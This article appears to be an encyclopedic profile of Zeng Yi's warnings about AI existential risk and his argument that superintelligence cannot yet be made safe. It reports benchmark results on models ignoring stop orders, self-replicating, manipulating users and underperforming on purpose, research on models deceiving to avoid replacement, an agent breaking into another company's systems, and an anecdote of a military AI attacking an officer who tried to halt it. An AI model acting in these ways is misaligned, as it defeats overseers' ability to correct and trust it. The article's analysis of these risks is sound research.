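# Zeng Yi's warnings that AI may threaten human existence, 2023–2025

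## Who Zeng Yi is and what he signed

Zeng Yi (曾毅, often written Yi Zeng in English) is a Chinese researcher who studies artificial intelligence and its ethics. He made his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. He has told the UN Security Council and Chinese newspaper readers that AI could ruin human society, and he signed three international statements on the subject between 2023 and 2025. A different Yi Zeng publishes on attacks against language models, and their work tends to get mixed up in library searches.

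An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that approaches or reaches human ability across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Zeng distinguishes sharply between AGI and superintelligence in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; 彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue with the commentator Peng Fei that the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, printed on 9 January 2026. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool with wide uses. Superintelligence, he says, would be close to a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that humans could hardly follow, let alone control. Under these definitions, a ban on superintelligence would not cover AGI.

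### Career and posts

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, which tries to produce intelligence by modelling how brains do it. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, an account of his lecture at Peking University on 5 November 2025, mentions the influence of the film *Artificial Intelligence*, in which scientists build an emotional machine modelled on the human brain. He advised the students to think big and start small, for instance by simulating a single neuron. He thinks today's AI is poor compared with a brain because it processes information without understanding any of it.

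In May 2019 Zeng led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a Chinese initiative on the research, governance and long-term planning of AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists advisory posts he has held, including seats on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General announced in October 2023, and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. In China he has sat on the national committee for AI governance and on the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. He therefore advises the government whose rules he comments on, which is relevant to judging his candour.

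He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that this institute appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. They also count Zeng among the notable figures who built the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that China presents abroad as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. An interview on the Guangming news site, *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (邢, 2026), gives his newest titles as chair professor at Renmin University in Beijing and head of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference.

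### The three statements

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first statement in March 2023. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed in the first weeks, including Zeng. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of his colleagues, notes that another prominent Chinese figure, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* recalled in 2025 that the laboratories largely ignored the proposed pause.

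The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released the second statement, a single sentence, at the end of May 2023. The signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center explains that it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, counted more than 370 signatories at the launch, three of them Chinese: Zeng, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University.

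The Future of Life Institute launched the third statement on 22 October 2025. The text appears in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates March 2026, five months after the launch. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

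Signing these texts meant endorsing quite different things. Signatories of the pause letter backed an immediate pause by particular companies, with a set threshold and minimum length. The extinction sentence calls the risk a priority without specifying what to do about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and continued building AI, which the sentence did not rule out. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a long commentary from the week of the launch, places the 2025 text between the two. The 2025 text goes further than setting a priority, because it names something nobody should build yet. But it does not restrict ordinary AI systems, and a signatory who thought superintelligence was decades away would not have expected it to stop any current project.

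The 2025 text is in one respect the most demanding of the three. The pause had a minimum of six months, after which the signatories could have declared themselves satisfied, but the prohibition would last indefinitely if scientists never agreed that superintelligence is safe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, played this down in the press release. He said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction.

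Dean Ball, an American policy writer, thought the conditions hid the hard part. He could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule, and he feared that enforcing one worldwide would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they share an aim and work out the plan afterwards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to child labour, which campaigners rightly opposed before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". These replies address the charge of vagueness but do much less to address the objection about enforcement. That objection applies more strongly to Zeng than to signatories who left the matter open, because he wants an international body with real power to act.

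A reader of the same commentary, who had signed, made the opposite complaint, that the prohibition should have covered AGI too. The reader argued that someone who has built a true AGI needs only more hardware or more copies of it to get superintelligence. This challenges Zeng's distinction between a tool and a life-like being. If the reader is right, a signatory who exempts AGI is allowing most of the work needed to reach superintelligence.

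### His reasons for signing

Zeng explained his first signature in an interview with Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai daily, on 12 May 2023 (沈, 2023, *对话曾毅*, "A conversation with Zeng Yi"). He said that generative AI was developing fast enough to turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. Companies were all moving into large models, he said, and few of them talked about how to prevent harm. He argued that a six-month pause was necessary because people had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively, before they were ready for the risks. He did not think six months would be enough to think the risks through and guard against them, but he regarded the pause as a trial that was better than no preparation at all.

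His examples in that interview are all near-term: synthetic disinformation that erodes social trust, and organisations that hand responsibility to software that cannot bear it. He ranks the threat from AI alongside climate change and adds that it may be more urgent. He does not mention extinction in his answers, but less than three weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

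Zeng defended both statements in an essay published on 4 June 2023 in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, keeps the full text online. He writes that neither statement is "aimed at impeding the development of AI" and that both look for a path to its steady and healthy development. In his view, most people who build AI want to benefit humanity, and for that reason the public has a right to know about the dangers and developers have a duty to reduce them. He argues that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war because all three are hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill on a vast scale. He concedes that only a minority had signed so far, but expects a majority to follow once a minority has raised the alarm.

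This is a fair description of the extinction sentence, but it fits the pause letter less well. The letter asked laboratories to pause some of their work, and Zeng had just told Wenhui Bao that the proposed pause was too short. The two accounts agree only if "the development of AI" means the field as a whole, including its uses in health and education, and the pause affects only a handful of the largest training runs. That is probably what he meant. It is also the most acceptable way to make the case in a country whose leaders treat AI as a source of growth, and he has kept to it. In the interview by 邢 in November 2026, he repeated that safety rules exist to advance steady and healthy development. He also rejected the idea that safety and development have to be balanced against each other, saying research had shown that a model can be made highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve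 problems.

Zeng's reasons for signing the 2025 statement are harder to establish from his own words at the time. An unsigned blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), quotes him in English as saying that there was "no solid scientific evidence or practical method" to ensure the safety of superintelligence. The post gives neither a source nor the Chinese wording, and it presents him as a commentator rather than a signatory, so the quotation deserves little weight by itself. The People's Daily dialogue is much better evidence. When Peng opened by asking why so many scientists and public figures had signed, Zeng answered that people fear the unknown. He said everyone hopes that a superintelligence would be "super-altruistic", but nobody can rule out that it would be "super-evil". In his question, Peng described the statement as an appeal to *postpone* (暂缓) superintelligence,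 where the English original has "prohibition". The softer verb is defensible for a ban with conditions for lifting it, though a Chinese reader would not guess from it how strict those conditions are.

### Where he has made his case

Zeng's best-known appearance outside these texts is his briefing to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first meeting on the risks of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that opposes building superintelligence, quotes him as warning of "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and long term. He also signed the statements from the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together.

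In 2026 he reached larger audiences. On 12 February China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, ran English excerpts of the People's Daily dialogue. On the evening of 29 April (30 April in Beijing), he joined a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's I-AIIG, according to that institute's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). All four argued that loss of control over advanced AI is plausible and that current assessments may understate the risk. In September the state broadcaster CCTV interviewed Zeng after an OpenAI agent had broken out of a security exercise and into another company's systems. In that report, 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), he said that such an agent doesn't intend to harm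 anyone and that the real risk is that it finds unacceptable ways to solve its problem.

### How far to trust a Chinese expert's public words

Outsiders often wonder whether statements like these express a belief or serve some other purpose. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prudent people in China generally do not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, intellectuals have considerable leeway in their own fields, so what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think. The essay adds that some experts may talk about AI safety out of vanity, to count themselves among the world's farsighted scientists, and that this is more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is.

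Vanity doesn't explain Zeng's case well, because he was publishing principles in 2019 and runs an institute that seems to test models. Self-interest is harder to dismiss, because his institute, committee seats and invitations all depend on people taking the danger seriously. That gives him a reason to talk about risk, but no particular reason to sign a letter asking for a halt just as Chinese policy was, according to Singer and colleagues, turning from controlling content towards promoting innovation. The Party's most prominent endorsement of AI safety up to that point came in July 2024, more than a year after his first two signatures. He signed them ahead of the official line, which makes them better evidence of belief than if he had been following it.

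Singer and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the wider circle around the safety association, writing that its experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, while the government's backing probably has more to do with gaining a place in global discussions. Doubts about the state's motives are therefore no reason to doubt Zeng's sincerity.

A second check is whether he tells Chinese audiences what he tells foreign ones, and he changes his emphasis less than the association does. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. On 4 July 2026, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always been present, which is close to what he told the Security Council three years before. The popular news site Guancha (观察者网) made this its headline, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*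 (2026). His reason was that people have not yet found a way to keep AI from exploiting human weaknesses (reposted report, 华侨网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). The forum draws foreign guests, so the speech alone would be weak evidence of what he says at home, but the headline was for Chinese readers.

The Chinese version of the People's Daily dialogue is more alarming than the English one, the opposite of what one would expect if the concern were staged for foreigners. In the Chinese text, Zeng cites research in which leading language models used deception to avoid replacement and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. He asks what superintelligence would do if less advanced AI already does this. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), omits this passage and his remark that failed alignment (an AI system whose goals do not match what humans intend)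 and loss of control are the central risks. The Chinese text ends by warning of a danger that is 万劫不复, roughly "beyond all redemption", which the English renders as "irreversible and perilous". An editor may have made the cuts simply to save space. The reassuring Global Times essay also appeared in English.

His frankness has limits, or at least patterns. Guancha used the word for extinction (灭绝) in its headline, but the People's Daily text does not contain it. In that text, he praises China's own governance initiatives and says that developed countries with advanced technology have the greater duty to prevent a reckless race. The incident he discussed on CCTV was American. In 2023 he criticised AI companies for rushing, without naming any or exempting Chinese ones. His public statements are therefore decent evidence that he believes in the danger, but poor evidence of what he thinks about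 the conduct of particular Chinese laboratories.

The official line has since moved towards him. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about. In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Zeng now risks much less by talking about such things than he did in 2023, so his recent warnings are weaker evidence of his private views than his early signatures are. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) points out that the Qiushi article does not call for slowing down, whereas Zeng had written in People's Daily ten months earlier that it would be better to slow the pace a little and get the foundations of safety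 right.

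## The danger he sees in AI that understands nothing

Like many others, Zeng warns that AI more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, but in 2023 he put more weight on the danger from systems already in use. He calls these short-term AI, as distinct from long-term AGI and superintelligence, and thinks they could threaten human survival because they understand nothing.

### How a tool could become lethal

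In his June 2023 essay for Global Times, Zeng calls today's AI "merely an information processing tool that seems intelligent". His reason, which he had given Wenhui Bao a month earlier, is that a language model has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others, see things from another's position or feel empathy, and therefore cannot really understand emotion. If someone types that they are unhappy and the model asks how to cheer them up, he thinks it has only connected one piece of text with another, even though it appears to understand the feeling.

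The essay extends this point from feelings to death. A tool without understanding makes errors that people cannot predict. If one of its operations happened to endanger humanity, the tool could not recognise the danger, because it would not know what humans, life or death are. People might not notice in time either.

An AI that understands nothing is dangerous only if people give it something important to do, and Zeng thinks they are too willing to. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) he objected to chatbots that write "I think" and "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model. He called this misleading and irresponsible because it gives people a wrong idea of what is advising them. By April 2026 this had become the centre of his case. In Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, a transcript of the Capitol Hill panel,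 he says "we don't need a superintelligence" for a catastrophe, since a misunderstanding of current AI is enough. He blamed companies for encouraging the misunderstanding, and mentioned a journalist who did not believe him when he explained that AI has no emotions.

When Sanders asked how AI could escape human control, Zeng named two conditions: people hand it the decision, and they cannot perceive when or how to step in. The second gets worse as systems process information too fast for anyone to check. The whole argument then runs as follows:

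1. Current AI processes information without understanding it.
2. It therefore makes errors that people cannot foresee, and it cannot recognise a deadly one.
3. People trust it with serious decisions anyway.
4. They may fail to notice a deadly error in time.

### Human weaknesses, and which danger comes first

In the 2023 essay, Zeng describes a second way AI could lead to disaster, by exploiting and worsening people's hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding. At the Security Council, he applied this to diplomacy, saying that nobody should automate negotiations between countries because AI could amplify deception and distrust. His own published text of the briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, also warns of catastrophe from automated diplomacy but doesn't mention deception or distrust, so the UN record is the better guide to how he thinks that catastrophe would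 happen.

He also warns of deliberate misuse. Networks can spread AI-made disinformation worldwide. Autonomous weapons threaten human bodies, which are weak by comparison, and he expects people to abuse the technology as it proliferates. These dangers don't depend on AI lacking understanding, because someone who wants to start a riot or kill a crowd could also use a tool that understood its job perfectly.

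In 2023 he called short-term AI the more pressing danger, mainly because companies were already racing to release the current tools, while he thought people might be able to deal with superintelligence if research on it began at once. Disinformation was one of his main examples of the urgent danger. He has since at least partly reversed the order. In the China Daily excerpts of February 2026, he says that repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can handle typical problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation, and that the "real challenge" is superintelligence.

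But he still warns of short-term danger. In November 2025, two months after the China Daily piece, he told students at a Yenching Academy panel that current systems already pose "substantive threats to humanity". The most charitable reading is that engineers can fix a leaky model but cannot correct the public's belief that a chatbot understands them, though Zeng doesn't draw this distinction himself.

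### AI as a mirror

At the panel Zeng also argued that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data. His institute had identified 94 classes of safety threat, he said, and every one has a counterpart in human society. Because AI reproduces these behaviours, he described it as a mirror in which people can see their own dark side. He predicted that AI would be able to use "100%" of the unsafe behaviour that people have shown.

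The 94 classes come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of tests, published in February with Zeng as a corresponding author. The first of its three tiers covers familiar problems such as hate speech, privacy and agents that ignore instructions. The second covers robots, scientific misuse, social manipulation, the environment and existential risk, and the third covers eight industries. Safety researchers wrote the first test cases, a language model generated more from them, and people screened the results. The team also adapted good existing tests where available.

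The team tested 22 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For most risks, they used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. For hidden behaviour, such as underperforming on purpose, they compared a model's answers in a neutral setting with its answers under pressure. In some tests they added jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

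| What the test looked for | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content, asked for directly | 0% (three models) | 11.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Harmful content, with jailbreaks | 0.07% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 45.3% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Ignoring an order to stop | 2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100% (three models, including GPT-5.2) |
| Psychological manipulation | 0% (two Claude models) | 100% (fifteen models) |
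| Malicious self-replication | 0% (Grok 4) | 100% (three models) |
| Unsafe military decisions | 2% (two Claude models) | 58% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Encouraging over-reliance on AI | 10% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 96.1% (two models) |

The models did well on harmful content, which companies have worked on longest, and much worse on newer risks. (For stop orders, Tong and colleagues also list two models at 0.09% and 0.11%, which look like fractions mislabelled as percentages.) The last row is most relevant to Zeng's argument. In tests of whether models deepen people's dependence on AI, 17 of the 22 gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time, which fits his worry about misplaced trust. The figures still need some caution, because GPT-4o judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, the existential-risk tests record what a model writes about a scenario rather than what it does with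 real tools, and companies have since released stronger models.

None of this supports the mirror claim. The paper does not match its 94 classes with human precedents, and the number depends on how finely one divides the risks. *AIR-BENCH 2024*, by the other Yi Zeng and colleagues, for example, draws 314 categories from government regulations and company policies. The list of 94 was also likely to look human whatever AI is like, because the researchers based their cases on laws, industry standards, game theory and social psychology, which are mostly about people.

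Some classes fit the claim easily, since people also refuse orders to stop and cheat on tests. Self-replication fits less easily, because people don't copy themselves onto other computers to survive. It fits if it is described as self-preservation, but almost any behavior would fit a description that broad. Another class includes models that misread a photograph because it contains a misleading word, which isn't misconduct.

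The claim that AI learns all of this from human data is doubtful too. Tong and colleagues trace their tests of risky agents to DeepMind's work on agents that learn from rewards. Such agents can find loopholes by trial and error without any human text about cheating.

The mirror comparison also fits poorly with Zeng's first argument, because if people have already done everything that AI does, its errors should be easier to foresee. He answered at the panel that people do not expect a machine to be "that evil". That may explain why they fail to foresee deceit and hostility, but not the strange malfunctions in his 2023 essay.

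### Does the danger depend on missing understanding?

The danger probably doesn't depend on AI's lack of understanding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council just before Zeng and attributed the threats to misuse and unpredictability. Clark said that people lack an understanding of the systems, and compared this to building engines without the science of combustion. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that serious risk needs a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets the system act. Bengio agrees with Zeng that AI could exploit human weaknesses, for instance by persuading someone to act for it, but he doesn't mention understanding in any of the three conditions.

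In his most vivid example, Zeng told Yenching Academy students about a military AI ordered to eliminate targets at all costs. When an officer tried to stop it, the AI classed the officer as an obstruction and tried to attack. Zeng called this a true case but gave no place, date or source, so it is weak evidence. Even as a story, it shows a fault in the order, because the AI had correctly worked out that the officer was keeping it from its targets.

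The benchmark gives a further reason for doubt. In Zeng's view none of the 22 models understands anything, yet three ignored the order to stop in every test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 2%, so something other than understanding must explain the difference, most likely training. Tong and colleagues write that current safeguards filter suspicious wording without grasping the intent behind it, which is close to Zeng's premise, but they did not test that explanation. Zeng could reply, correctly, that a low failure rate in tests guarantees nothing in a situation that nobody tested, but this is also true of people.

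Zeng's warning would still hold if he were wrong that AI understands nothing, because it requires only that AI is unreliable in ways people cannot foresee and that people trust it anyway.

He may well be wrong, because it is hard to describe an AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis as a tool that only seems intelligent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

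Zeng's likely defence is in his undated lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. There he presents Alan Turing's view that a machine that behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as a human, and asks whether people should question it. He plainly thinks they should. He could say that a correct proof shows performance but has no bearing on whether Claude knows what dying is.

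But if understanding affects what a system does, the proof is evidence that Claude has some, at least of mathematics. If understanding has no effect on behaviour, its absence cannot explain why AI makes dangerous errors. Zeng could argue instead that AI understands numbers but not death, which is more plausible but narrower than the claim he has been making since 2023. Achievements like this one do strengthen another part of his argument, since people will trust a system more readily after it has solved a famous problem.

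### A nuclear alert

Zeng has mentioned nuclear weapons several times without working through an example, so this one is hypothetical. A government uses an AI system to combine satellite and radar data and advise whether an attack has begun. The system receives a pattern unlike anything in its training, perhaps from a rocket test in unusual weather, and reports an attack with high confidence. A human analyst might wonder why an enemy would start a war with a single missile. The system gives no weight to the deaths its false alarm could cause, beyond whatever penalty for false alarms its designers chose.

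The system's good record makes the danger worse, because it gives officers good reason to trust the system. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. It would run for about 27 years, on average, between false alarms. Yet about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

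The officer on duty has only minutes to decide. Zeng told the Security Council that human control of weapons must avoid "cognitive overload", and in his slides he asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe, next to the example of one person steering three aircraft at once through a brain-computer interface. An officer who formally decides but has time only to repeat the system's conclusion is a weak safeguard. Human weaknesses add to the danger, since distrust between the two governments makes the alarm believable and a fabricated video of a hostile speech could remove the last doubts.

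The danger in this example comes mostly from misplaced trust and too little time, and only slightly from the AI's lack of understanding. A faulty radar could start the same chain of events, and a second, independent sensor could stop it without understanding anything.

### Extinction or a lesser catastrophe

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained in Stuff (2023) that the signatories of the extinction statement had offered no tangible scenario. Zeng's essay, published the next day, partly answers this complaint. It explains how AI could kill people without meaning to, but not how it could kill everyone. Disinformation and failed negotiations might lead to wars, and autonomous weapons might make them deadlier, but humanity has survived many wars. A nuclear exchange would come closer to killing everyone, but Zeng spoke to the Council of potentially catastrophic risks to civilisation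 and did not argue that nobody would survive.

At the same meeting, Clark gave the example of an AI that helps with biology and could therefore help to make biological weapons. This is arguably a better candidate than anything in Zeng's short-term passages. Zeng's institute tests models for this danger, using requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5.6% to 94.4% across the 22 models. The danger again comes from a person with a plan, whether or not the AI understands what death is.

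Zeng speaks of extinction in the near term because, he says, humans lack protection against AI that exploits their weaknesses. That is a reason not to rule extinction out, but it does little to show how likely extinction is. A blunder by a tool could kill millions before anyone noticed, but to kill everyone it would have to continue while people were trying to switch the tool off.

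## Why he says superintelligence cannot yet be made safe

A superintelligence might well be able to stop people from switching it off, though Zeng doesn't claim to know that it would try. His central claim is that there is so far no practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, and no scientific evidence that it can be made "safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk for humans", as he put it to Sanders in April 2026. In Pekingnology's transcript, he recalls saying this "on the web" in connection with the 2025 statement. The unsourced blog quotation from the week of the launch has nearly the same wording, so his recollection makes it more credible.

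Zeng's claim covers both the method for making a superintelligence safe and the evidence that it is safe. Even if a company built a safe one by luck, his objection would stand as long as nobody could tell that it was safe.

Zeng's claim that superintelligence cannot yet be made safe is weaker than the claim that safety is impossible. Sawsan Haider, for instance, argues that complete control of AGI or superintelligence, meaning full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of the word "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Zeng's claim is close to the second use, but limited to the present. He told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI". If safety were really impossible, that would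 be a reason never to build superintelligence, but a present lack of knowledge is a reason to wait.

### From ants to human feedback

The best-known part of his case is a comparison. In the June 2023 essay, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance keeps online, he writes that AGI and superintelligence may exceed human intelligence so far that they "view humans as ants". Many people believe, he adds, that superintelligence will compete with humans for resources and may even threaten their survival. He reports this as a common belief and does not argue for it. (He also puts AGI on the dangerous side here, which fits badly with his later description of it as a tool.)

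In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues supply the missing step with an argument from earlier researchers that superintelligence might drive humanity to extinction by disregarding human needs, as people disregard those of animals. People build on the land where a species lives, seldom intending to exterminate it. But ants have thrived despite this, so the comparison alone supports indifference rather than extinction. The extinction claim also requires the assumption that the superintelligence would want so much land, energy or material that too little would be left for people.

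Zeng also stresses that people will design superintelligence, or at least its first version, whereas ants had no part in designing humans. Sanders read Zeng's words back to him: if humans can't treat other kinds of life with kindness, why should a superintelligence treat humans with kindness? Zeng answered that he sees an opportunity in the comparison, because people could become more humane and so teach AI to be altruistic. He politely disagreed with Krueger, who had drawn a darker conclusion from it.

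Zeng told the Security Council in July 2023 that nobody had yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so "may take decades to achieve", according to his text of the briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security*. He had been a little more optimistic in his June essay, where he hoped that early research might be enough. He doesn't say what would count as a practical reason. People's usefulness to the system wouldn't be enough, because a system that outperforms people at everything has little need of them. Another possible reason is reward, but *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's doubts that a superintelligence working for rewards under human control would trust people to deliver them, or to notice when it had earned them. That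 leaves the system's own values, and the question of how exactly people could get those right.

In the China Daily excerpts, Zeng warns that even minor deviations between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its capabilities would amplify them. A hospital might, for example, tell an AI to shorten its waiting list. A weak system would reshuffle appointments. A stronger one might discover that the list shrinks fastest when sick people stop asking for treatment, and it might be good at persuading them to stop. Both systems have the same flawed goal, which omits health, but the stronger one has more power to act on it. Alfonseca and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of an AI that must maximise happiness and finds it more efficient to destroy all life and simulate happy thoughts on computers.

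A system that intelligent would probably know what the hospital meant, but it could know what people want without wanting it too, as a successful swindler does. Understanding the hospital's intent therefore wouldn't supply the missing reason to protect people.

Zeng also says in the same excerpts that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method for giving AI human values, "will likely prove ineffective for superintelligence". In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. He connects the method's likely failure with self-awareness, arguing that a being with a mind of its own would need to develop morality from within and that rules imposed by people would not be enough.

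There are better grounds for the same conclusion that don't require a mind. Raters can only reward what they can judge. If a superintelligence submitted the design of a new kind of reactor, they would reward the design that looked right to them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a second problem, theoretically possible in large models, in which a model follows the desired objective throughout training and switches to another one in use. Feedback during training would not reveal the switch. Still, if RLHF failed, that would rule out only one method, and Zeng says much less about why the others would fail.

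### Gödel, Turing and provable safety

At the Capitol Hill panel, Zeng made a more general argument from mathematics. He said that David Hilbert had asked for completeness, decidability and consistency, and that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that the three do not hold. He concluded that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI may not apply", and that people should therefore maximise the level of safety "before we move up".

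The history needs correcting. In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a formal basis that was consistent (it never proves a contradiction), complete (it proves or refutes every statement) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can tell whether any statement follows). Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic, with rules a machine could list, must be incomplete and cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every case. These results rule out completeness and decidability but not consistency, which Gödel's theorem assumes.

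Turing's result bears most directly on safety: no procedure can always tell whether a program, given some input, eventually stops. Suppose such a procedure existed. Someone could then write a program Q that takes any program's code and uses the procedure to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If it does, Q runs forever, and if it doesn't, Q stops. When Q is given its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so the procedure cannot exist.

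Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm. Take any program P and input x, seal P off from the world so that it can do no damage by itself, and write:

```
def trap():
    P(x)
    do_harm()
```

The program `trap` does harm if and only if the program P stops. A checker that could determine whether any given program will ever do harm could therefore also determine whether any given P stops, which Turing proved impossible. So no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.

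A particular program is another matter. Consider one that sets the dose on a drug pump:

```
def dose(reading):
    d = model(reading)
    return min(max(d, 0), 5)
```

The only assumption needed is that `model` always stops and returns a number, which a step counter with a default answer can ensure. The second line raises any negative number to 0 and lowers any number above 5 to 5, so the program never orders more than 5 millilitres. This proof is complete, and it holds even if `model` is a huge neural network that nobody understands. Melo and colleagues propose the same design in general form, in which a judge inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

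Melo and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their approach. If the program runs in a loop, as it does when developers turn a language model into an agent, a guarantee about each output does not cover their combined effect. A thousand permitted doses could still kill the patient. Checking every input in advance is possible in principle for a system of fixed size, but an input of only 300 bits has about 10^90 possible values. Someone also has to write the judge. "Never more than 5 millilitres" is easy to state in code, but "never harm humanity" is not, and Melo and colleagues regard that definition as the main practical difficulty.

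Alfonseca and colleagues published the final version of their paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, and newspapers took it to mean that nobody can control superintelligence. Their theorem assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They considered restricted programs but rejected them, arguing that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too broad for the limited programs that engineers can now verify, such as those that schedule trains.

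The main reply came a month later from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It argues that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it isn't obvious that running them would be intelligent. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about control, also notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice, and treats this as a serious source of risk.

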